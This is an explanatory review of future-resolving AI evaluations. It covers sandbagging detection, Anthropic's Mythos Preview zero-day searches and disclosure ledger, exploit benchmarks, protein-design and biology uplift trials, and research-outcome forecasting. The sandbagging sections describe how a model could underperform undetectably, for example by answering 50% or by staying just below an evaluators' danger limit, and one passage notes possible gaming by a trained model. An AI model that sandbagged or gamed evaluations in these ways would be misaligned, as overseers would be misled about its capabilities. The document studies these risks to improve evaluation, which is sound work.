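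The same reasoning applies to forecasts. A model that reports 10% when its actual estimate is 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.73 by that estimate, nearly three times the score for always answering 50%. Evaluators could reverse its forecasts and get good ones. But a model that answers 50% avoids the check. The check also failed on the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness*. When told to underperform, they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

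*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) tries to use this habit as a warning sign. One small Llama model told to underperform chose option E or F in 58% of its answers. A more sophisticated model could presumably spread its answers more naturally, and a numerical forecast has no answer positions to favour.

Asking a model whether it sandbagged is also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to two Llama models that had not been trained to sandbag. The larger model falsely confessed three times and the smaller one six times.

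Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, borrow a more promising method from educational testing. They estimate the probability that a model passes a question as

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model with ability equal to the difficulty has an even chance of passing. If a model fails many easy questions but passes hard ones, its pattern of answers is improbable at any level of ability, which suggests that it may be holding back on some of them.

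The team tested this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious. When the models changed their behaviour on only some questions, the method caught at least 80% of cases, at a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models. It can't catch a model that holds back equally on every question, because that model just looks less able. To catch such a model, the team compares its ability with an earlier estimate. The experiment used tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the method works on tests of capability.

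To use this method on future-resolving tasks, evaluators would have to estimate the difficulty of each new question from how other models did on it, which ForecastBench already does after questions resolve. They would also need an earlier record of the model's ability. A sharp drop from one month to the next would be suspicious. But a new model has no record, and if it does no better than its predecessor, it may simply be no more capable.

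*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why a careful sandbagger is hard to catch. In its simulation, an agent faces 50 tasks and chooses one of five actions on each, from very dangerous to almost harmless. The agent gains from dangerous actions, but the evaluators stop it if its total danger score reaches a limit. If it stays below the limit, they release it and it can do what it likes. With a generous limit of 1,000, the agent's best strategy is to take the most dangerous action on the first five to ten tasks and then be more careful, but with a limit of 200 it has to become careful much sooner.

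The team then compares how probable a series of scores would be if the agent were following this strategy and if it were incapable. This test is almost perfect when the limit is 500 but can become almost useless when it is 100, because a capable agent then has to behave very much like an incapable one. Dyer and colleagues suggest not letting the agent find out how strict the limit is. Their test also assumes that evaluators know the agent's strategy, and an agent that knew of the test could choose a different one.

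Scoring the answers later would make it harder for a model to aim just below a limit. The simulated agent adjusts its behaviour to its running total, but a model answering questions about the future can't, because nobody has scored its responses yet. To be confident of staying below the limit, it would have to hold back more than if it knew its score. This doesn't apply if the model can check its own success, for example by running an attack it has written.

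Evaluators can also train the model to change what it believes about the test, as Haroen and colleagues did. If a model's scores fall after it learns that high scores have bad consequences, it was probably capable of more. If the scores don't fall, this proves little, because the training may not have convinced the model. The training may also give the model a new motive, so a drop shows how it would respond to that motive, not that it was already sandbagging.

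### When the developer holds back

A developer can make a model look weaker than it is, even if the model wouldn't sandbag on its own. The red team trained Cedar and Oak to underperform, which shows how far a dishonest developer could go. Taylor and colleagues think such models may be harder to detect than ones that learn to sandbag by accident. Such a model doesn't need to write down any reasoning about when to hold back, so reading its reasoning won't help.

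But a developer can get a low score much more easily by giving the model poor tools, too little time or only one attempt. Poor tools alone can hide most of an ability, as they did at first with GPT-4 Turbo. With future-resolving tasks, the developer can also choose questions so hard that even a dangerous model would fail, or questions that won't resolve until after the release. It can do this without knowing any of the answers. A hash commitment proves when the model responded, but not that the developer tried to get its best work. Publishing the tools, prompts and questions in advance at least lets outsiders criticise them before the results come in.

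A developer could report a low score in good faith, unaware that the model is capable of more. Taylor and colleagues warn that an unsuccessful attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model may only hide it. Training a model not to refuse harmful requests can also fail if the model stops refusing openly but still performs below its ability.

The developer could also submit a weaker model under the stronger one's name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest catching this by comparing the submitted model's answers to a fixed set of questions with answers collected earlier from the model the developer claims to be using. The same model can answer a question differently each time, so the team measures how much its answers normally vary. An evaluator could save the answers from the test and repeat the questions after the release, though a difference could also mean that the developer had legitimately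 updated the model in between.

After release, outsiders can give the model new tasks of the same kind with better tools and prompts. If it does much better than the developer reported, the original test probably understated its ability. This is useful evidence about the developer, but it comes after the decision the test was supposed to inform, and outsiders can't run these tests on a model that the company uses only internally. Independent evaluators therefore need access before release, including the ability to train the model, which Haroen and colleagues also recommend.

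## Finding software flaws that nobody yet knows

Evaluators can often check a newly found software flaw within minutes, whereas they can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. Anthropic's search for zero-days with Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, is the clearest working example of a future-resolving task outside forecasting.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, give two reasons for searching for unknown flaws. The model had nearly saturated Anthropic's existing security benchmarks, and success on published flaws could come from memory. They saw some evidence of the second problem when they asked the model to attack known flaws in Linux and, in a few cases, it referred to published walkthroughs.

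### How the test works

The evaluators put a program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet connection and ask the model to find a security flaw. The model reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the program to test the guess. It then reports either no flaw or a flaw with a demonstration that others can repeat. Many copies work in parallel on different files so that they don't all find the same flaw, and a final copy filters out reports that are correct but trivial. In almost every case, no human helped after the first request.

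The team concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it is meant to use. They chose these partly because a standard tool, AddressSanitizer, detects them while the program runs. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 flaws that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real.

Logic flaws are harder to check. A login page that admits people without a password may never crash, because the program is running as written, so someone has to decide what the designers intended. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check does not work for these flaws, so these tasks resolve more slowly and less certainly.

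### What the model found

The model found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD during a set of about a thousand runs, which together cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an attack that gave an outsider complete control of a server. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it found flaws that an attacker could reach over a network but failed to exploit any of them remotely.

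Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. By 2 November, Anthropic was reporting similar figures for a larger sample of 1,868 findings, with 88% exact agreement and 97.9% within one level.

The second figure is much less impressive than it looks, because the scale has only four levels (low, medium, high and critical) and the outside firms rated just 55 of the 1,868 findings as low. A model that answered "high" every time would have been within one level in 97.1% of cases. It would have matched the firms' rating exactly in only 65%, so 88% exact agreement does show some skill.

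The software's maintainers rate the flaws as less severe than the contractors do. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compared the model's and the maintainers' severity ratings for findings that both had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, though they may also have reasons to understate a flaw's severity.

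### Commitments that are slow to open

When Anthropic published the results, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Describing the rest would have helped attackers, so Carlini and colleagues published 15 hash commitments to reports and working attacks. These covered web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. The team promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

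The deadline for a flaw reported on the day of publication was 20 August 2026. In mid-July the post still showed all 15 hashes and none of the documents. Most were probably not yet due, but one was about a cryptography library flaw that had become public on the morning of the post. Anthropic's policy is generally to wait 45 days after a patch before giving full details, so it could have published that document in late May. A hash proves very little until Anthropic publishes the document. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files could be empty.

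Anthropic started a larger public ledger of hashes in May, and it had 7,349 entries by 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hashed file contains a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings. Revealing one of these files doesn't open the commitments from April, even if both cover the same flaw, because the ledger hashes a different document with a different hash function.

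The ledger started poorly. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found in June that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit unrevealed and that 168 more would reach it within a month. The next update came around the start of September. By November the dashboard listed about 95 public records in CVE, the standard register of software flaws. Outsiders can now check a fair number of individual findings, but they could check hardly any in April, when the results were influencing decisions about who should have access to the model.

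### Whether a discovery must be genuine

Carlini and colleagues argue that "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine" because the flaw can't have been in the training data. The argument holds for memory of that particular flaw, provided nobody had described it publicly.

Other people sometimes found the same flaws first. As of September, the ledger had revealed 18 findings that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, a start-up called AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. But Anthropic may take months to report a flaw after its model finds it, so a patch that predates the report doesn't prove that the answer was available to the model. The patch has to be compared with the date the model found the flaw, which the ledger gives once the report has gone out. Even when someone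 else was first, a model working offline could have used the earlier discovery only if it was in the training data. Duplicates therefore undermine the count of new flaws more than the evidence that the model can find them.

A previously unknown flaw can also be of a known type. Carlini and colleagues attribute the results partly to the models' "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", and note that most human attackers also reuse known types of flaw. The results do not show that the model can invent new kinds of attack, though a working attack is no less dangerous for following a known pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of flaw.

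A more serious doubt is whether the ability was new. AISLE claims that some small, openly available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, and TechRadar describes a paper in which GPT-5.5 rediscovered some of the flaws attributed to Mythos. Recognising a flaw that someone has already pointed out is easier than finding it in a large program. Still, earlier models might have made some of the April discoveries if anyone had paid for as thorough a search. In that case, the discoveries would still be genuine, but they would be poor evidence of a sudden jump in ability.

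### No denominator

On 22 May, six weeks after publishing the zero-days, Anthropic called for more benchmarks. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe the April search as a qualitative evaluation, useful for showing what a model can do but not for measuring it precisely. They had relied on it because no public benchmark for writing exploits was hard enough for Mythos Preview at the time.

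The main obstacle to precise measurement is that nobody knows how many flaws a program contains. A model that finds ten has done extremely well if there are twelve and poorly if there are a thousand.

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution gives a rough estimate here. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws, a second finds 50, and 20 are the same. The second search found half of what the first had found, so it presumably found about half of all the flaws, which makes the total

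$$\frac{40 \times 50}{20} = 100.$$

The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two language models trained on similar material will tend to notice the same flaws, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither model could ever find.

Comparing two models by the number of flaws they find doesn't require knowing the total, but it is still hard, because the later model often searches different programs, or the same ones after maintainers have fixed what the earlier model found. For example, the command-line tool curl is one of the most heavily audited programs, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview reported five flaws. Only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. The low count may be due more to the earlier scanners than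 to Mythos Preview's ability.

Differences in spending also make it hard to compare models by the number of flaws they find. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded after Anthropic's partners got access to the model. The total was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the effort, and an older model with that budget might also have found many of the flaws. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly a large advance in writing attacks, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less certain. Later claims of progress face the same difficulty. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*), but a higher count alone would not establish this.

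One of Anthropic's internal tests avoids much of this by counting starting points instead of flaws. It runs each model once on the same 7,000 or so entry points into about a thousand open-source projects, and grades the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets, all fully patched, so there was no published fix it could have learned from. Nobody has to know how many of the entry points lead to a flaw, because both models face the same ones. However, the test is private, and it combines finding flaws with exploiting them. It also becomes less useful over time, because once maintainers fix the ten flaws, a later model has to work either on safer software or on flaws that are now public.

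### Tests on known flaws

Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a piece of software contains, so a test that asks models to find them can't measure what share they found. Most benchmarks avoid this problem by using flaws that people have already found and patched. The number of tasks is then fixed, every model gets the same ones, and a program can check the results. However, a model may then succeed because it remembers the flaw from its training data.

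| Test | Tasks | What the model starts with | Mythos Preview's result | What keeps the answer from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day search | Unknown number of flaws | Source code | Thousands of possible flaws | Nobody has found it |
| ExploitBench | 41 patched flaws | The flawed program and the fix | Full attack on 21 | No reliable barrier |
| ExploitGym | 898 patched flaws | A description and an input that triggers the flaw | Attack on 157 | No reliable barrier |
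| SCONE-bench, 2026 version | 12 exploited contracts | The contract | All 12 | The knowledge cutoff |
| Windows patches | 21 patched flaws | The program before and after the fix | Full attack on 8 | The knowledge cutoff |

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a flaw and has to turn it into an attack. An automatic grader checks for 16 abilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker likes. The grader replays each attack with the program's memory arranged differently, so an attack that relies on a copied memory address fails. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model reached it on any of them in the same set-up.

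The flaws and their fixes were public, but at least one of the attacks seems to have been new. Seunghyun Lee, who co-created the benchmark, had privately discussed the same plan with someone who had written an existing attack, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out without a published account of the technique to copy. A test on a known flaw can therefore still have an undiscovered solution, although evaluators may recognise it only if an expert looks closely.

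ExploitGym covers V8, the Linux kernel and many other open-source programs. Its main version switches off some of the usual defences and allows two hours per task. Mythos Preview broke in 226 times, but 69 of these attacks used a different flaw from the one in the task and were excluded, leaving a score of 157. Opus 4.6 scored 15. Counting only attacks that use the assigned flaw makes scores comparable, but it excludes the kind of result that would count in a search for unknown flaws.

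ExploitGym also has a mild form of the denominator problem. Its creators told Epoch AI that probably only 60 to 70% of its 898 flaws can be turned into a full attack. Mythos Preview solved 17% of all the tasks, or about 27% of those that are likely to be possible.

SCONE-bench is a compromise between testing on known flaws and testing on unknown ones. It tests models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, and measures how much money they can steal in a simulation. Its first version used 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For the May 2026 comparison, Cheng and colleagues used only 12 exploits, all reported after 1 January 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model in the test. With eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

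The dates make memorisation unlikely if the training cutoff is accurate. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from two contracts, one that no other model exploited and one that only one other model did. Twelve tasks are also few for comparing models, and Mythos Preview has already saturated the test.

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) used the same approach for 21 Windows flaws that Microsoft patched in January and February 2026, after the cutoffs of all the models they tested. The models received what an attacker would have on the day of the patch, including the old and new versions of the program. Mythos Preview produced eight complete attacks, which cost $15,700 in total, and the other models produced none. Attackers can learn from a public patch, and much real harm comes from flaws that the vendor has fixed but users haven't yet patched, so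 a test limited to unknown flaws would miss an important danger.

A benchmark's name doesn't always show whether it uses known or unknown flaws. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists ZeroDayBench, despite its name, among the tests built by hand from publicly recorded flaws. SEC-bench Pro uses 344 disclosed flaws in browsers and Linux, of which the best system reproduced 58%. While building and running the benchmark, the team also came across two unknown flaws in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 reward from Google, and a third flaw, in Firefox's JavaScript engine, that turned out to be a duplicate.

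### SWE-Test's alternative

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *SWE-Test* to testing models on known flaws, because a list of known flaws is a biased sample of an unknown total and a model that finds a different, real flaw gets no credit. They also object to using only flaws from after the cutoff, because this only delays contamination.

The team replaces the search for flaws with a question that always has a checkable answer. As a program runs, it chooses between branches of its code, for instance depending on whether a file is longer than a certain limit. The team first runs real programs on millions of automatically varied inputs, which is called fuzzing, and notes when an input reaches a branch that no earlier input had reached. The model then gets the source code and has to write an input that reaches the same branch. The team already has one such input, so it knows that the task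 is possible, and it can check the model's answer by running the program.

The benchmark has 60 of these tasks, from 16 programs. The best system solved 50% by reading the code alone, and 55% when it could also ask how close each attempt had come. The answers are already known but kept secret, so there is no published solution to memorise. The team can also generate more tasks from other programs.

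A third version sets no target. The model starts with the inputs from 72 hours of fuzzing and tries to reach as much of the remaining code as it can. If the percentage of code reached rises from $c_0$ to $c_1$, the score is

$$\frac{c_1-c_0}{100-c_0}.$$

A model that raises coverage from 60% to 70% scores 0.25, because it has reached a quarter of the previously unexplored part of the program. The denominator is now that unexplored part, which evaluators can measure.

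However, a test can run faulty code without revealing the flaw. Shi and colleagues themselves mention the 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a program for processing video. Fuzzers had run the faulty line more than five million times without detecting the problem. Finding it would not raise a model's coverage score on SWE-Test.

The team did record the bugs that five models found during 12-hour searches of 11 programs, which gives some idea of whether the simpler tasks predict real discoveries:

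| Model | Target branches reached, with feedback | Confirmed bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max (preview version for the bug search) | 55.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, apart from a tie. Five models and 13 different bugs are too few to establish that this pattern holds generally, and none of the leading American models were tested. But the agreement is encouraging for evaluators who want to track progress between more expensive searches for unknown flaws.

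### Every success has to be repaired

Evaluators have more to do after a model finds a zero-day than after a forecasting question resolves, when they only record a score. Somebody has to confirm the flaw, tell the maintainers and keep the details secret until a patch is out. The flaw existed before the test, so finding it gives defenders a chance to fix it, but the evaluators now hold information that others could steal and use in an attack.

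Anthropic pays six outside firms to check its models' findings, and says on its dashboard that this human review limits how quickly it can report them. Its May update on the project, in which Anthropic describes finding flaws as vastly more straightforward than before, adds designing and installing patches to the bottleneck. The totals support this:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
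| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic more than tripled the number of flaws it had reported, but the number it had found but not reported still grew from about 21,400 to 32,900. Not all of these are real or distinct. The outside firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many findings it had reported duplicated other findings of its own.

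Garrity doubts the confirmation rate because by September the ledger had more withdrawn entries (245) than fixed ones (202). This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and issues a new hash. Garrity's worry about delay is stronger, because in June the backlog looked likely to take about 2.4 years to clear, and criminals could find many of the same flaws in that time.

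The extra work also falls on people who never agreed to take part in an evaluation. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its findings to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Volunteers run many open-source projects, and a false report takes up their time too. *Anthropic's Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* limits the company's searches of closed-source software to programs it has permission to test.

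However, a few confirmed attacks on well-defended software are enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, so an evaluation doesn't need to find thousands of flaws. Evaluators who only want to know whether a model has crossed a threshold could agree with maintainers on a few programs to test, set a budget beforehand and stop when they have found as many flaws as the maintainers can fix.

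## Experiments run after the model has answered

Evaluators who ask about elections or inflation have to wait for the outcome, and those who search for software flaws don't know how many there are to find. In the sciences, evaluators can avoid both problems by recording the model's response, running an experiment themselves and scoring the response against the result.

The model can answer with a prediction or a design. For a prediction, the evaluators describe an experiment and the model forecasts the result, for example by giving a 70% chance that a new training method will beat the old one. For a design, the model proposes something to test, such as a molecule, and the experiment shows whether it works. A working design is less likely to be due to luck than a correct prediction, because most possible designs fail.

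A new experiment also gives the model less to copy, because nobody has bet on the result or written about it. But the people running it can influence the result more than people waiting for an election can. They could repeat the experiment until they like the outcome, or decide afterwards what counts as success. They should fix the procedure and the pass mark before they start, and ideally let somebody else take the measurements.

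### Proteins designed first and measured later

Anthropic followed most of this procedure in a protein design project that it published on 18 August 2026. The aim was to design minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein, as many medicines do. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the results, and *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) gives the technical details.

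Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview received the names of the targets, a 16,000-word protocol, internet access and a computing budget. They chose where on each target a protein should attach, ran open-source design programs and delivered 30 designs per target, ranked from most to least promising. In each campaign, a model worked on either 14 targets at once for 48 hours or a single target for 24 hours. Anthropic's staff restarted crashed sessions but made no design decisions.

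Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio in Lausanne and Twist Bioscience in South San Francisco, then made the proteins and measured whether they attached to their targets. Anthropic shuffled the sequences first, so neither company knew which model had produced a design or how the model had ranked it. Neither company saw the other's results.

| Campaign | Targets with usable results | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
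|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 13 | 390 | 88 (23%) |
| Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 13 | 390 | 104 (27%) |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 15 | 450 | 158 (35%) |
| Opus 4.8, one target at a time | 2 | 90 | 4 (4%) |
| Total | 15 | 1,320 | 354 (27%) |

The models produced working binders for 14 of the 15 targets, though one of these yielded only 3 binders from 90 designs and another only 1 from 30. The exception was maltose-binding protein, for which none of the 90 designs worked. A sixteenth target clumped together during the measurements, so Anthropic excluded its 120 designs. The 22% to 35% range of success rates in Anthropic's announcement leaves out the last campaign in the table, which covered two hard targets. Of the two models, only Opus 4.8 produced binders for one of those targets, TNFα.

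Anthropic wrote the rule for combining the two companies' measurements only after both had reported. The rule made little difference to the number of binders, which is 336 using Adaptyv Bio's classification alone instead of 354. The two companies' results agreed for 89% of the designs both had measured.

The models could have copied proteins already known to work. To check, Shanehsazzadeh compared every tested design with the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures. For 98% of the designs, no protein in the archive shared even 30% of the sequence. The competition entries for some of the same targets are in another database, ProteinBase, and Claude itself ran the check against that database during the campaigns.

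The models may still have benefited from knowing what had worked before. Most of the targets are well studied, and the reading material included results from design competitions on four of them. Anthropic added two newer targets, 15-PGDH and GDF-8, to check that the models could succeed without relying on recorded successes. On these, Mythos Preview produced 1 binder from 30 designs and 14 from 30, respectively, or 25% overall, compared with 37% on the other 13 targets. The lower rate could reflect the lack of recorded successes or harder targets, and two targets are too few to tell which.

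It is also hard to say how much the models added to the specialised programs they used. Their top-ranked designs worked 49% of the time, compared with 28% for all ranked designs, so the rankings were informative. But a score calculated by three structure-prediction programs separated good designs from bad ones slightly better than the models' rankings, which were largely based on such scores. Similarly, the forecasting systems that stayed close to the market price did no better than copying it.

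Anthropic says 10% to 15% of designs typically work in campaigns today, but those campaigns involved different targets. For the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs worked, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries that the same laboratory had measured. Shanehsazzadeh cautions that this is not a controlled comparison, because the entrants had different budgets and rules. A fairer test would have a person or a simple script run the same programs with the same protocol and budget.

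The project is strong evidence that the models can do skilled biological design. It is weaker evidence about what an amateur could do with them, because experts wrote the protocol and used several trial runs to improve its instructions for managing the work. Anthropic has since published the protocol, so an amateur could now use it too. The company regards protein design as useful for both medicine and weapons, and blocks it in the generally available Claude Fable 5.

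### Tests whose results already exist

The Dyno task, which Anthropic uses to assess whether a model could help create novel biological weapons, also involves designing biological sequences. According to *Dyno Therapeutics*, an online profile of the company, the model must predict the function of sequences in a test set before it designs new ones.

The answers to at least the prediction step exist before the model starts, so the task depends on Dyno keeping them secret. Evaluators can, however, score the predictions immediately and give every model the same questions. They can also compare models with the people who have taken the task, whereas the protein binder project had no matched human group. But people have been taking the task since 2018, and each participant is another possible source of leaks.

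*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions in a wider range of sciences. Its 405 questions cover experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after 31 March 2025. The outcomes were already public when the models answered, so *SciPredict* is not future-resolving. It relies on knowledge cutoffs and disabled web search to keep the models from seeing the outcomes.

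The team considers the papers newer than the models' training data. However, one of the 15 models, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, more than eight months after the earliest papers could have appeared, so its training data may include some of the results. If so, they didn't help much, because the models answered only 14% to 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts answered about 20% correctly.

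The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence or feasibility ratings they gave, so someone planning experiments would have had little idea which of their predictions to trust. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at recognising what they can predict.

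Sehwag and colleagues relied on published results for their questions but still spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of experts' time on them, or about $830 and 18 hours per question.

### What novices achieve with a model's help

The tasks so far test what a model can do by itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a trial of what people could do with a model. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial, which is the 153-participant one that CSIS cites.

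The participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025 they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. Everyone had four hours of training in using the models before being assigned to a group. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

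Each participant worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. After learning to use a pipette, they had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus commonly used in gene therapy. They also had to measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no protocols. Participants chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used a language model.

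The researchers' preregistered main measure was the share of participants who completed all three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

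The secondary results were more favourable to the models:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. This fell just short of statistical significance.
- Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But it was one of several secondary comparisons, and one of them may look significant by chance.
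- People with language models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average.
- When the researchers broke the later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the language model group completed 21 of them.

After seeing the data, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The planned comparison found no benefit, and readers can tell from the registration that this estimate was added later.

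The conversations help explain the results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, the people with language models found them less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without had become more convinced that a language model would have helped them.

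No model could have memorised whether a particular student's cells would survive. The models had probably seen many published laboratory protocols in training, but this doesn't undermine the result, because someone trying to make a weapon could benefit from the same knowledge. The group without language models could also look up protocols online, so the comparison measures what the models added. A null result could mean that the models lacked the knowledge, that novices didn't know how to get it out of them, or that knowledge was not the main obstacle. The distinction may not matter for judging the danger from amateurs using those models over eight weeks.

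It matters a lot for judging later models, which may give more accurate advice or require less skill from the people questioning them. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026. Six days later, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview.

### Predicting which research idea works better

Evaluators can run AI research experiments without a laboratory, but the first studies of whether models could predict the outcomes of such experiments used existing results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed models two ideas for the same research goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked them which had done better on a set of benchmarks.

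Without special training, leading models did no better than chance. The team then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and let it search for related papers. It chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 new pairs. On a harder set of 45 pairs, it scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. Testing only the model without this training could have led evaluators to conclude wrongly that it couldn't learn the task.

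Each of the 1,585 pairs included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's cutoff, but the results were public by the time of the test. To rule out contamination more firmly, the team also used ideas from 35 unpublished projects. Researchers had already spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each project, so they knew the results before the system was tested. After the team removed ties, 33 pairs remained, and the system chose correctly for 21 of them (63.6%).

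This result is encouraging but not conclusive. Random guessing would get at least 21 out of 33 right about 8% of the time. Each pair also compared a new idea with an existing baseline. If new ideas usually fail, a system could do well by always choosing the baseline, and Wen and colleagues don't report how that strategy would have scored.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) followed this up in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, using 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 77.1% on pairs it had not seen, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. They split the ideas at random within each period into training and test sets, so the test did not measure performance on ideas newer than the training data.

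The small model lost its advantage over GPT-5 on a separate set of results from 2024 or later in other fields, such as speech synthesis. It scored 45.7%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Guessing would score about 25%, because a model had to give the same answer when the ideas appeared in the opposite order. One version of the small model often justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues consider this justification superficial. It could also be a sign of gaming, since newer methods often do beat older ones.

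Evaluators can do without experimental results by asking experts which research proposal they prefer. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs of AI safety proposals. Agreeing with experts is different from predicting results, because researchers can agree on a proposal that turns out not to work. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study often agreed with one another but predicted results no better than chance.

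### AI research experiments that nobody has run yet

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) used the full future-resolving design. Kanke gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven papers on language technology from August and September 2026. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments and ranked them by how much they were worth running. It also set a numerical threshold for each experiment and gave a probability that the result would pass it.

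The experiments on a paper began only after every model had committed its forecasts. Another AI model then wrote the code for each experiment and ran it, without seeing the forecasts or rankings. Kanke deleted the results this model had submitted and reran the evaluation on a machine the model had never used, which makes tampering with the score much harder. Of 415 proposed experiments, 412 produced a result.

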